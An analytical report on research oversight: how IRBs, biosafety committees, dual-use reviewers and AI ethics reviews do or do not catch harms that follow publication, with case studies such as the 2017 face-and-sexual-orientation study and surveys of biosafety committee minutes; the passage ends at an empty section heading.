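# How well research review boards catch harms that come after publication

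## What it means for a review to catch a later harm

Research review is the examination of a study by people other than its authors, before the work starts or before its results become public. Universities, funders, journals and conferences all practise it. Much of the system grew out of scandals over the treatment of people in experiments, and most of its rules still concern what happens while a study is under way. But some harm comes after publication, because a published method, dataset or computer model can reach anyone, including people who want to hurt others with it, and nobody can recall it once copies have spread. Biologists have argued over this danger for decades, mostly over experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar danger when they release a new model. It is hard to establish how often reviewers notice such dangers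 in time, partly because different reviewers look for different things.

### Who reviews research, and when

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that approves research on human participants before it begins. About 2,300 of them operate in the United States, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Some experts GAO interviewed said that boards at universities and hospitals consist largely of unpaid faculty members, physicians and hospital staff who fit the reviewing around other work. A board can require changes or refuse approval. It can also suspend or end an approval if a study departs from the board's requirements or brings unexpected serious harm. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) restates this power for research under one federal agency.

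An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) also reviews experiments before they begin, focusing on containment. Its members are typically biologists, safety specialists and people from the surrounding community. They decide which laboratory precautions an experiment with engineered genetic material needs, and they can withhold approval until they are satisfied with them. Many committees already cover other biological hazards. A draft policy from NIH, the main US funder of biomedical research, would extend the federal rules to all biohazards (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

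Dual-use reviewers ask whether someone could use the results of biological research to cause harm. They have traditionally reviewed dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is life-science research that experts would reasonably expect to yield knowledge or products that could be directly misapplied to cause serious, widespread harm. In July 2026 the US government replaced its DURC rules with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The new policy focuses on the disputed kind of gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous. Gain-of-function research in general gives an organism a new or stronger trait. A project's lead scientist must state in writing whether the project might be of the disputed kind. If it might, the scientist and an institutional review entity (IRE), a committee of at least five members with life-science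 expertise, weigh the risks and benefits together. If the project is being considered for federal funding, a federal panel then advises the funding agency.

Funders have strong influence because they can refuse to fund a project. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), peer reviewers check proposals for biohazards, and staff then go through a safety checklist before an award, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

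Journal editors get involved after the experiment is over. They can send a manuscript to security specialists, ask for cuts or decline to publish. The U.S. Government policy suggests that editors consider stricter review for risky manuscripts but does not require them to.

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, where volunteers judge papers for technical merit and can refer a worrying one to a smaller group of ethics reviewers. The conference chairs then decide what to do. They usually ask for changes and very occasionally reject the paper. Some conferences have also asked authors for an impact statement, a passage on the possible social consequences of their work. Many papers are already online by the time anyone reviews them.

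Predeployment review means testing and judging an AI model's risks before its release. Company staff do most of it, sometimes with outside testers or government institutes, and executives normally decide whether to release the model, restrict it or wait. Releasing an open-weight model is as final as publication, because anyone can download its parameters.

### Participants, bystanders and everyone else

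Research can hurt three groups of people, of which participants are the most familiar. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, researchers withheld effective treatment from the men they were studying, and IRBs exist in large part to prevent a repeat.

Conducting a study can put bystanders, people who never enrolled in it, at risk. In some trials of possible HIV cures, participants stop taking their usual drugs so that researchers can see whether the virus returns. If it does, participants can infect others. At a 2021 workshop, Donn Colby, a physician who works on such trials, described two cases in which participants infected their regular partners, even though the researchers had counselled those partners beforehand. The workshop's proceedings appear in *Review of Third-Party Research Risk*, from OHRP, the federal office that oversees IRBs.

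At the same workshop, the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman limited bystander harm to harm that follows directly from the research activities, "as opposed to the knowledge such research activities generate and their ..." Harm that comes from the use of published results, data, code or models is downstream harm. In 2001, for example, researchers engineered a strain of mousepox, a virus of mice, that could defeat vaccines. GAO recounts the worry that terrorists might apply the same technique to smallpox. Containment measures and consent forms do not reduce that risk. The workshop's organisers left downstream harm off their agenda, but it is the only one of the three harms that matters for judging whether reviewers catch dangers that come after publication.

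Downstream harm can come from misuse, which is the deliberate harmful use of a result by someone other than its authors, or from unintended social effects. PRIM&R's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* (2022), an essay from a professional association for research ethics, gives an example of each. Critics of a 2017 study that claimed to recognise sexual orientation from photographs of faces thought repressive governments might adopt the technique. The unintended harm came from an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to pick out patients who needed extra care. Its designers had taken past spending as a sign of medical need, so Black patients, who had spent less because they had less access to care, received less help than they needed.

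Accidents are distinct from misuse, even when they result from a publication. US policy uses the word biosafety for protection against unintentional exposure or release, and biosecurity for protection against theft, misuse and intentional release. A leak from the original laboratory is a failure of biosafety and harms bystanders. If a second laboratory repeats a published experiment and has a leak, the harm follows from the publication but still isn't misuse. The distinction matters for scoring a review because a committee can be very good at preventing leaks without assessing what others will do with the paper.

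### Flags, misses and false alarms

A reviewer or author flags a project by marking it for closer ethical or security review. If that review finds no real concern, the flag was a false alarm. A miss is an unflagged project that led, or could well have led, to serious downstream harm. Sensitivity is the share of truly risky projects that a review flags. The base rate is the share of all projects that are truly risky.

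Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a university reviews 1,000 projects and that ten of them are truly risky.

| | Truly risky | Not risky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 50 (false alarms) | 56 |
| Not flagged | 4 (misses) | 940 | 944 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Ten of the 1,000 projects were risky, a base rate of 1%, and the reviewers flagged six of them, a sensitivity of 60%. Because risky projects were so rare, only about one flag in nine was correct, even though the reviewers wrongly flagged just 5% of the harmless projects. If only one of the 1,000 had been risky and the error rates had stayed the same, about one flag in 85 would have been correct. So a long run of false alarms does not show that reviewers are careless, though it may well lead them to stop flagging projects.

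Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The reviewers in the table judged 946 projects correctly, but a committee that flagged nothing would have judged 990 correctly while missing every dangerous project.

### Five conditions for preventing a later harm

Flagging a risk does not prevent harm by itself. For a review to stop a later harm, five conditions must hold: the harm falls within the board's remit, the project reaches the board, someone recognises the risk, the board can change the outcome, and someone later checks what happened. The probabilities multiply, so if each condition held in four out of five cases where the earlier ones held, all five would hold in only about a third of cases.

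A review board's remit can exclude a whole class of harm. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, the government's online code, IRBs should not weigh the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so a board can approve a project with disastrous uses and still have done its job correctly. From the public's point of view that is a miss, though it would be odd to call it a lapse of attention by the board's members.

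Failures of referral, in which a project never reaches the board that could judge its risk of misuse, are harder to notice. Daniel Nelson, former head of the human-research office at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave the OHRP workshop a long list of studies that might endanger third parties. He said more than half would not count as human-subjects research, and perhaps most of the others would qualify for exemptions. Similarly, according to PRIM&R, much AI research bypasses IRBs because the data are held by companies, carry no names, or are already public.

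In US dual-use review, referral starts with the scientist's own written statement, and the scientist has the most to lose if the project is referred. The U.S. Government policy tries to offset this by requiring the institution to vouch for the statement and the funding agency to look for risky projects that both the scientist and the institution overlooked. A false statement can also lead to a loss of eligibility for federal life-science funding for up to five years. These checks are too new to have a track record.

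Whether reviewers recognize a danger depends on their expertise and on how unlikely the danger must be before they can set it aside. The 2026 policy counts research as having dangerous potential if people with relevant expertise would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". It leaves out outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Some threshold is unavoidable, since almost any work on a pathogen could in principle go wrong. But when a result astonishes the scientists who produced it, their proposal will usually have passed review. The policy therefore requires scientists to halt work that may have turned into dangerous gain-of-function research and to notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. This again relies on the scientists to notice the change.

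Whether a board can change the outcome depends mostly on when it reviews the work. A funder can prevent an experiment, but a journal editor can only keep one account of it out of one journal, after the authors and their colleagues know the result. Some bodies can only advise. The new federal panel, for example, makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides.

Following up on approved research shows whether researchers kept to the conditions of approval, and over the years it could teach reviewers which dangers they tend to overlook. US agencies do some follow-up of the first kind. GAO found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carried out an average of 133 IRB inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and that OHRP aims for three or four routine ones a year. Together, that is about one inspection a year for every 17 of the 2,300 boards. Inspectors check whether boards follow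 the regulations, but they do not go back to old approvals to see how the research turned out.

### Why the record is hard to read

Calculating sensitivity requires counting the misses. In the invented table, these are among the 944 projects that no one examined again, and real institutions seldom re-examine such projects. The current biosafety rules, which NIH (2026) compares with its proposed replacement, require institutions to report significant accidents, illnesses and violations within thirty days. These categories don't include a paper that helps a stranger do harm several years later.

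Prevention is even harder to measure, because a harm that did not happen cannot be observed. SACHRP (2023), the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting research participants, considered how to measure whether IRBs prevent harm. It noted that the abuses that led to the creation of IRBs seem to have become rarer, but that better training of researchers or greater openness in medicine might explain the change. Separating these causes would take a randomised trial or some other comparison, and SACHRP cited none that had done so. Agencies instead use proxies such as staff training, accreditation and properly kept minutes. A harm also does not prove that a board failed, since boards approve reasonable risks and some of those risks result in harm. Downstream harm is far harder to measure than harm to participants, because researchers have participants' names and medical records,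 while the victims of downstream harm may live in another country and the person responsible may never cite the paper.

Counting disasters does not avoid the problem. For its 2026 report, GAO reviewed literature on the riskiest gain-of-function research and interviewed eight experts. None of the literature identified an outbreak or illness that had definitively resulted from such work, and seven of the experts knew of none. The eighth said the research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt." Depending on whom one believes, then, the research has either caused no known disasters or caused one of the worst in a century. Even if the eighth expert is right, the pandemic would have been a research accident, which would reveal little about the misuse of published results.

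Review may also work by deterrence. A scientist who expects a committee to object may never write the proposal. The committee's files will then show few flags and no refusals, just as they would if it had recognised no harms. Deterrence can also move work to private funding or another country without reducing the risk.

Outsiders often cannot see even which projects reviewers flagged. The US health department tells other federal bodies how many projects involve certain higher-risk pathogens, but it does not share the number more widely. GAO recommended that the department publish key information on its risk reviews, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed. There are good reasons for some of the secrecy, since a detailed list of dangerous experiments would be useful to an attacker. But it also prevents researchers outside government from checking how well the reviewers perform.

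A few methods test directly for what reviewers miss, such as planting a bad project to see who approves it. *Participant Protection Is IRBs' Mission but Difficult to Measure* recounts that GAO once sent a deliberately unethical fake study to three independent IRBs, and one approved it. Three boards are far too few to yield a rate, and the test concerned participant protection, but someone could also plant a project with a hidden potential for misuse. Organisers can also give the same paper to two separate groups of reviewers, as the AI conference NeurIPS has done. This measures consistency, but two groups can agree and both be wrong.

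Another method is to re-examine projects that nobody flagged. The U.S. Government policy lets the federal panel randomly audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declared no concern. At the invented university, an audit of the full quarter would cover 236 of the 944 unflagged projects and would on average find one of the four misses, provided the auditors recognised it. They would have about a one-in-three chance of drawing none of the four, and would then estimate the review's sensitivity at 100% when it was actually 60%.

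## Human-subjects boards and the rule against weighing long-range effects

Most federally funded research on people in the United States falls under the Common Rule, a set of regulations that many agencies share. Before approving a study, an institutional review board (IRB) must find the risks to participants reasonable in relation to the benefits they can expect and the importance of the knowledge that may result. Under the same provision, 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), boards should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among those risks. This exclusion also covers misuse, because a criminal who uses a published method is applying knowledge gained in the research.

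Boards still count the value of the knowledge in a study's favour. Suppose researchers play cloned voices to volunteers over the telephone to learn what makes a fake voice convincing. A board would weigh the volunteers' embarrassment at being fooled and the risk to the privacy of their recordings against the value of the findings, perhaps to banks that want to detect fraud. It would not count the help that the same findings give to fraudsters as a risk.

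In *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Hausman noted that the regulation refers to the importance of knowledge, not its benefits. Dangerous knowledge can be very important, so a board that took the test literally would treat a more important discovery as a better one, regardless of how people later used it. Hausman doubted that the drafters believed this, and suggested that humanity might be better off not knowing how to make nuclear weapons. Excluding long-range effects does at least keep a board's job manageable. But the exclusion also covers participants, so a board does not have to count harm that a study's findings later cause to the people who took part.

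### Where the clause came from

The wording goes back to a national commission that Congress set up in 1974 to study the ethics of research on people. In 1978 the commission recommended that boards not consider the long-range effects of applying knowledge when they assess risk, and gave as an example an effect on public policy towards one segment of the population. The health department, HHS, proposed a similar rule in 1979 and made it final in January 1981.

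HHS (1981) summarised more than 500 public comments in the notice that accompanied the final rule. Few concerned this clause. Some commenters called it unclear and wanted it deleted, while a few others agreed that boards should ignore long-range effects. HHS kept it, explaining that boards should consider what may result from conducting the research, not its possible effects on public policy.

Neither the commission nor HHS argued for the rule at length, but related disputes suggest the reasons for it. Many commenters objected to letting boards judge whether a study's methods suited its aims. Some warned that this could undermine academic freedom and stifle new ideas, and HHS dropped the requirement. Others argued that compulsory review of research without federal money would be prior restraint (censorship in advance) and so violate the First Amendment. Social scientists had particular cause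 to worry, because studies of welfare, schooling or crime often bear on policy, and a board member who disliked the policy a study might support could have voted against the study. The clause removes that ground for refusal. HHS's discussion of the clause does not address weapons, crime or any other misuse of research.

The commission wrote that long-range consequences could matter to an institution's decision about whether to host the research, and that the board could advise the institution's leaders. The 1981 rule let institutions refuse research that a board had approved, but it did not ask boards to tell those leaders about any concerns over later uses.

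### How far the exclusion reaches

Some harms follow publication so quickly that they may not count as "long-range." A study can shame a community on the day it appears, before anyone has applied its findings. SACHRP pointed out in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that the regulations do not forbid boards to consider people outside the study. It recommended that boards do so whenever the risk to those people is greater than the ordinary risks of daily life.

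SACHRP proposed a test of "causal proximity" for deciding which of these harms a board should consider, based on how directly and immediately the harm stems from the research. One of its examples is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. The results could stigmatise the families of young offenders generally, which SACHRP considers a direct effect that careful design and publication could reduce. But if the authorities responded by putting such families under surveillance, the harm would be speculative and outside the board's concern. Similarly, a report on a cluster of teenage suicides could expose grieving families whom readers can identify. A board should guard against that exposure, but not against the possibility that an insurer later refuses those families life cover.

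The committee does not apply the line consistently. One of its examples of harm to outsiders is a study of whether credit scores predict professional performance, which could worsen discrimination against poorer applicants for hospital training posts. Much of that discrimination would occur only if hospitals began to use the scores, which looks very much like applying the knowledge gained. Hausman drew a simpler line that puts every harm from a study's findings outside the board's responsibility.

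Even on SACHRP's more generous reading, misuse appears to fall outside what boards should consider. The committee noted that a harm can be highly probable and still causally remote, and it thought boards should leave out secondary effects even when they are serious and common. Misuse depends on a decision by someone unconnected with the study, so it would count as remote however likely it was. None of SACHRP's fifteen examples, which range from infected sexual partners to stigmatised communities, involves someone using a published method to build a weapon or repress people.

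### Projects that no board sees

The clause does not affect much research on data and software, because those projects never come before a board. The first federal regulations, in 1974, exempted none of the research they covered, according to the National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language*. The 1981 rule defined a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains either data through intervention or interaction, or identifiable private information. It also exempted most surveys and interviews, the observation of public behaviour, and the study of existing records. HHS hoped that boards with less routine work would concentrate on the projects that most deserved their attention, and acknowledged that most social science would leave their jurisdiction.

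Regulators have since revised the details, but the current code, HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), still starts from a definition of the human subject and a list of exemptions. An AI project can fall outside the rules for several reasons. A team that trains a language model on public web pages interacts with nobody and collects nothing private, so it normally has no human subjects. A team that obtains hospital scans without names or other identifying details has none either. Research on identifiable information can be exempt if the information is publicly available. A program that searches for weaknesses in computer networks, or for toxic molecules, may use no personal data.

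All these tests are reasonable ways to judge danger to the people in the data, but they don't cover what the finished program can do. A program that designs poisons may get no review, even though a trial of a mild sleeping aid gets full review.

Whether a project needs board review can also depend on who funds it. HHS considered requiring review of all human research at any institution that received its research funds, but dropped the idea after its lawyers found no clear legal mandate for it. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) reports that most universities nonetheless require board approval for all nonexempt research on people, regardless of who funds it, partly because they fear lawsuits. These policies don't cover research at private companies, which usually have no federal research grants to lose.

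Reviewers can disagree about the data projects that do reach them. *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk* reports a panel of IRB experts' comments on template answers for studies that link existing records. The experts disagreed fundamentally over how risky such studies are. One said that a conservative institution might see more than minimal risk in a database study that another institution would consider harmless. These disagreements were about privacy, a subject boards know well. Approval also does not guarantee control of the data afterwards, as Duke University found when video from cameras on its campus spread well beyond the original project.

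In *Big Data Health Research and Group Harm* (2022), Megan Doerr and Sara Meeder examine medical research that applies machine learning to very large datasets. They argue that this research is increasingly likely to affect public policy and can harm whole groups, including people whose records were never in the data. The Common Rule gives effects on public policy as an example of what boards should not consider, so Doerr and Meeder ask whether the regulations now hinder proper ethical review. Their argument reverses HHS's 1981 assumption that effects on policy were a distraction from a study's real risks.

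SACHRP conceded that research on data that does not identify people can harm groups, and that IRB review does not cover such research. It assigned responsibility for these harms to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors, "among others". With so many parties responsible, each can easily assume that another has checked for them.

### What boards do in practice

Some boards do more than the regulations require. SACHRP asserts that many regularly consider risks to outsiders, though it gives no count. The best direct evidence comes from interviews by Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia University. He approached IRB leaders at 60 institutions, every fourth one on a list of the 240 with the most NIH funding, and interviewed leaders from 34 of them. *Members of the Same Club* (Klitzman, 2011) reports that he also interviewed 12 other members and administrators, for a total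 of 46 people, and that each interview lasted about two hours. An analysis of what they said about harm to groups and to society was published two years later.

*How IRBs View and Make Decisions about Social Risks* (Klitzman, 2013) found that boards struggled with harm to groups and differed over whether to consider it, how much weight to give it, and how to balance it against risks and benefits to individuals. Part of the difficulty is that harm to groups and harm to participants overlap. A finding that stigmatises an ethnic group also hurts members who took part in the study, so a board that ignores the group may be neglecting its own participants. Some dilemmas went well beyond any single project, such as how far researchers and boards are responsible for inequalities in health.

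If some boards weigh social harms and others do not, whether anyone flags a project depends partly on where the scientist works. Klitzman's study cannot show how often that happens, because it relied on what people said about their boards' practice and did not check their answers against records of actual decisions. The sample came from well-funded medical research institutions, and nearly half of those approached did not take part. The interviews also predate the present generation of AI. Even a board that considers harms such as stigma may never have considered misuse.

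There is little evidence on how well IRBs do even their central job of protecting participants. A 2011 systematic review found only 43 empirical studies of academic IRBs in the United States, according to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*. In a 2023 report, GAO recommended that OHRP and the FDA convene experts to examine ways of measuring whether boards protect participants.

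Without such a measure, boards can only rate their own work. In a recent survey of 148 IRB chairs, *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials*, 91% rated their board's work on the risks and benefits of early drug and device trials as excellent or very good, but more than a third did not feel very prepared for key parts of it. Two-thirds found early trials harder to judge than later ones. Still, a trial has a protocol, a known set of participants and staff who record injuries. A board asked to predict misuse would have none of these, and its confidence would be even harder to check.

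### The study of faces and sexual orientation

The best-known test of the exclusion is the 2017 study of faces and sexual orientation by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University. They took more than 35,000 pictures from public profiles on an American dating site, used an existing face-recognition network to turn each face into a list of numbers, and trained a simple statistical model on the lists. Given one picture of a gay person and one of a heterosexual person of the same sex, the model correctly distinguished them 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. People who tried the same task were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

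Stanford's IRB had approved the study. Under the Common Rule, a board reviewing such a project asks about the people in the photographs: whether their information is private, whether anyone could identify them from the published results, and whether the researchers have protected the data. The users had put their pictures on public profiles, and the researchers did not need to contact them. The risk was small by that standard, and nothing suggests that the board misapplied the rules.

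Critics were worried about people who live under repressive governments. GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, two American gay-rights organisations, called the work dangerous and flawed. The sample consisted of white Americans who had stated on a dating site which sex they were looking for, so the model might well fail elsewhere. If it did, a police force that trusted it would arrest the wrong people as well. Almost none of those at risk would have been in the dataset. The journal had already accepted the paper, but after the outcry it reviewed the ethics again before publishing.

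Wang and Kosinski replied that they had invented no new tool, that companies and governments already had the methods, and that people whose safety was at stake deserved a warning. This is a serious argument, and a board free to weigh misuse might have accepted it. It might also have asked what a warning needed to contain, and whether the groups concerned should hear it before everyone else. Because of the exclusion, no official reviewer had to raise these questions while the study could still change. Whether the approval counts as a miss depends on how likely it was that a hostile government would learn something useful from the paper, and the two sides never agreed on that.

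### Whether boards should keep the exclusion

Academic freedom is the oldest argument for the clause. The AAUP describes a growing number of complaints about IRBs over the years, especially from social and behavioural scientists, who feel that boards judge them by rules meant for medicine. About three-quarters of the research that boards review is clinical or biomedical, according to the AAUP's *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research*. If boards could refuse a study for what its conclusions might lead to, local opinion could block research on immigration, policing or inherited differences.

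Political pressure on research is real. *Submit a Comment*, an essay from the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, opposes a White House budget office proposal to require approval from political appointees for federal grants. If officials had a vague power to prevent harm to society, they could easily use it to stop studies they disliked.

A criterion as loose as harm to society would also give board members more room to act on personal motives. Klitzman's interviews showed that members may want to help the investigators they review, or may be competing with them.

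Two changes to the present rule would meet some of these objections without giving boards a general licence to censor. The government could still bar boards from considering effects on public policy but let them consider whether a method would help someone kill, defraud or persecute people. It could also revive the commission's idea and have boards advise on later uses without letting them refuse a study because of those uses. Neither change would remove the problem entirely, since people disagree about what counts as persecution, and a university administration under pressure may treat advice as a veto.

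A more practical objection is that few IRB members know how a terrorist would use a paper on virus transmission or how a fraudster would use a voice model. But boards can consult specialists, and they already rely on other committees for radiation and biological hazards. Hausman recounts a case at the University of Wisconsin in which surgeons wanted to transplant a monkey's liver into a dying patient until a human one became available. The patient had little to lose, but the operation might have introduced a new infection into the human population. The IRB considered only the risks to the patient, and felt able to do so only after it was assured that others had been alerted to the wider danger. The threat in that case came from the procedure and not from published findings, but the same arrangement could work for misuse if the board recognises a danger outside its remit and another body is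 ready to receive the referral.

Hausman's main argument is that having human participants has no bearing on whether a study's findings are dangerous. The scientists who engineered the vaccine-resistant mousepox worked with mice, so even an IRB with the widest possible powers would never have seen the project. Sending boards all research that might endanger outsiders would overwhelm them, while sending them only the human studies would split the same problem between different committees. Hausman also argues that boards, which belong to single institutions, cannot coordinate their decisions or speak for the people at risk, who never consented and should have some say.

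Other ethicists have reached the opposite conclusion. David Resnik and Richard Sharp, whom Hausman was answering, held that the general duty to avoid harm obliges boards to consider outsiders, but only those whom the research directly affects. More recently, *The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges* urged boards to assess the effects on society of portable brain scanners, which let researchers work far from any hospital. Part of its reasoning is that the boards already exist and may be best placed to lead.

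On misuse, Hausman seems to have the stronger argument. A review that covers only projects with human participants will miss a large share of the dangerous work, however wide its powers. But this is a reason to give the task to another body, rather than to no one. In the same article, Hausman describes a serious need to protect third parties and says that representative institutions should set the policy. The US government has since created such a policy for some work on pathogens, but most AI and data research still has no equivalent.

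### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

A group at Stanford tried to create an ethical review process for its own university that was tied to funding instead of to human participants, so that it would apply to any project seeking a grant from a participating programme. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the process, known as the ESR, and its first year.

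Applicants write a statement alongside their proposal, describing the risks their research poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and committing to ways of reducing those risks. The grant programme judges scientific merit as usual. A faculty panel then reads the statements from projects the programme wants to fund. The panel can accept a statement or send comments and ask for a better answer, more than once if necessary. Researchers receive no money until they complete the process. AI conferences have asked for similar statements, but only after the work is finished.

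The first trial was with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The panel's members came from nine fields, including anthropology, computer science, history, medicine and philosophy, according to Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. They reviewed six proposals for large grants and 35 for small ones. The panel asked for further work on all six large projects and ten of the small ones (39% of the total), and all 41 eventually passed review.

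The panel's most common concerns included harm to minority groups, people whom researchers had failed to consult, the make-up of datasets, and dual use. Dual use includes the misuse that an IRB must leave out of its review, and the panel often raised it about proposals that had already passed scientific review. Many of these projects might never have gone to an IRB.

In a survey of researchers who had been through the ESR process, every respondent was willing to submit future projects to it, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their research. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is wide, at 37% to 77%, which implies only about 26 respondents. Their funding also depended on the process they were asked about. Still, if even a third of them actually changed their designs, that is a considerable effect for a short statement and a few comments.

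Of the five conditions for preventing a later harm, the ESR does well on remit and referral. The panel may consider any effect on society, and applicants cannot avoid review by deciding that their own project is harmless. It also acts early, when the dataset or method is still easy to change. But its power extends only to the grant, so a researcher with other funding can go ahead. Some of Hausman's objections also apply here. The first panel consisted of professors at a single university, and the foreigners or minorities whom a project might harm had no seat on it.

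It is not known how well the panel recognises danger. Bernstein and colleagues evaluated it with surveys and interviews over one year, which is too short for most downstream harm to appear. Every project was eventually funded, so the record cannot be used to tell whether the panel would have stopped a dangerous one. An independent judgement of the same proposals would be needed to tell which of the panel's 16 requests for further work were justified and which were false alarms.

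The review process continued after its trial, and Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF’s Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) draws on five years of requiring it for the institute's grants. The organisers had changed the procedure by then, and the response describes the administrative difficulties of setting up such a review and their solutions at the time. The earliest projects are now old enough for someone to check what became of their results. Any harms the panel missed are most likely to be among the 25 projects it passed without asking for anything more.

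## Biosafety committees, which review containment and seldom misuse

Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) seem better placed than IRBs to notice a dangerous result, because most of their members know some biology and the committees also review projects with no human participants. At an American university with NIH funding, the mousepox experiment would have gone to an IBC, but the committee would mainly have asked how the researchers planned to keep the virus inside the laboratory.

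### Contained experiments with dangerous results

Biosafety is meant to prevent accidents, while biosecurity is meant to prevent theft and misuse, often through physical controls. For example, the federal Select Agent Program controls who may hold, use and transfer the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. The government's 2024 dual-use policy defined biosecurity more broadly to include protecting information and technology.

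Criminals can learn from an experiment that poses almost no risk of an accident. *Dual-Use Quickscan*, which presents a web tool for assessing life-science projects, gives the example of yeast that turns sugar into opiates and might one day let people make heroin at home. Yeast is easy to contain, but a drug producer could still learn which genes to add from a published paper on the work.

### What the committees decide, and who sits on them

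IBCs date from 1976, when NIH issued guidelines for work with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources. The scientists who had called for caution feared accidents, such as the escape of bacteria engineered to resist antibiotics. The NIH Guidelines are a condition of funding and do not have the force of law. Reviewers assess how dangerous an organism is, then set the containment, working practices, protective equipment and health precautions for staff. Containment ranges from biosafety level 1, for organisms that pose little risk, to level 4, for viruses such as Ebola.

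A reporter for the science magazine Undark sat in on three committee meetings in New York in late 2021 and described them in *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022). At one, members debated whether a study of a common gene-therapy virus belonged at biosafety level 1 or 2. At another, a laboratory wanted to work on both SARS and MERS, two dangerous coronaviruses, and a community member questioned whether its procedures would keep them apart. These are sensible questions about accidents, but the article describes no discussion of what outsiders might do with the results. Three meetings are a tiny sample, though.

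A committee must have at least five members, including two from outside the institution who represent the local community, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. These outside members are often scientists too. In 2004, The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* noted that those at the University of California, Davis, included a biosafety officer from Berkeley and an employee of a local biotechnology company. Stony Brook University lists ten members, including microbiologists, safety staff, a veterinarian and a student, but nobody whose listed role is security. Such a committee can judge whether a virus might infect a technician but may know little about what a terrorist would find useful.

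In 2003 a National Academy of Sciences panel proposed that institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) also be the first to review experiments that others might misuse, such as making a microbe resist vaccines or turning a toxin into a weapon. W. Emmett Barkley, a member of the panel, told Field (2005), in *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny*, that IBCs see research at its earliest stages, when thinking about misuse should begin. The panel also wanted a national board to advise the committees on hard cases. The Bush administration announced the board in March 2004 but took more than a year to name its members, so the committees heard about the new duty long before they could get guidance on it. Many institutions later gave their IBC dual-use responsibilities, in some cases by making it the institutional review entity as well.

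### What came back when Hammond asked for minutes

Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, thought the committees were unfit for the new job. In January 2004 he began faxing 390 of them to ask for the minutes of their last two meetings, which the NIH Guidelines require institutions to release on request. Eventually, 82% of public universities, 79% of private ones and 45% of biotechnology companies replied. But Field reported that only two-thirds of the public universities and 57% of the private ones sent minutes that showed a committee reviewing research. The University of Hawaii's biosafety officer sent minutes of two meetings and later admitted writing them from memory for Hammond.

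Some of the committees without minutes had been reviewing projects. The Medical College of Wisconsin said that its committee had reviewed 222 projects in three and a half years, and Rockefeller University reported 161, but both had done most of this by email. NIH officials thought many universities had misunderstood some loosely worded guidelines. A lack of minutes shows that an institution broke a rule, but not whether anyone read the research plans carefully. Hammond's request also did not test whether committees considered misuse.

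In 2006 Hammond tried a harder test, writing to all the registered committees to ask for three years of minutes. The Sunshine Project (2006) counted 436 of these committees that March. With Margaret Race, an ecologist at the SETI Institute, he selected 100 institutions that had laboratories at level 3 or above. They then looked up each institution's federal grants and checked whether its minutes recorded a review of the grants that seemed to need such a laboratory.

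| Relevant grants with a review in the minutes | Institutions |
|---|---|
| All | 2 |
| At least half, but not all | 11 |
| Some, but less than half | 28 |
| None | 27 |
| No relevant grants found | 32 |

Hammond (2007), in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, told Congress that he could verify full local oversight in only 2% of cases. That figure is a little unfair because 32 of the 100 institutions had no grants to check. The result is still poor for the other 68, since the minutes of 55 (81%) covered fewer than half of the grants or none. However, 73% of the 100 institutions did not routinely name the organisms in their minutes, so a committee could have reviewed a project and left nothing for Hammond and Race to match. The pair later published their evaluation, and Race gave a talk on the survey data in February 2008. The talk's abstract, Stanford University's *Institutional Biosafety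 Committees*, refers to "serious ongoing problems" and calls for the system's immediate improvement or replacement. Like the first survey, this one measured record-keeping and gave no information about misuse.

Hammond's testimony includes two cases that involve more than paperwork. In 2005 and 2006, the University of Wisconsin's committee reviewed and approved work at level 3 with complete genetic copies of the Ebola virus, although the Guidelines required level 4. The University of Georgia's committee was responsible for reviewing research at a federal poultry laboratory in Georgia, where experiments aimed to revive the main genes of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed at least 50 million people. When Hammond asked for the committee's minutes in 2003, he learned that it had not reviewed the experiments. This finding bears most directly on misuse, because the work could have yielded knowledge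 useful for a weapon. But the experiments were not referred to the committee, so the case cannot show whether it would have recognised the danger.

Other researchers, who surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010, found similar gaps. In the 2010 survey, nearly 30 institutions reported having no formal process to make sure that relevant experiments reached the committee, according to Undark. NIH does not audit committees, though it sometimes intervenes. Around 2007 it decided that Virginia Tech's committee was not working properly and made the members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist, later chaired that committee while seeking tenure, and had to tell senior colleagues whose approval he needed that their plans fell short. He concluded that a committee can work if it has a committed chair and strong support from the university.

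### How much attention misuse gets

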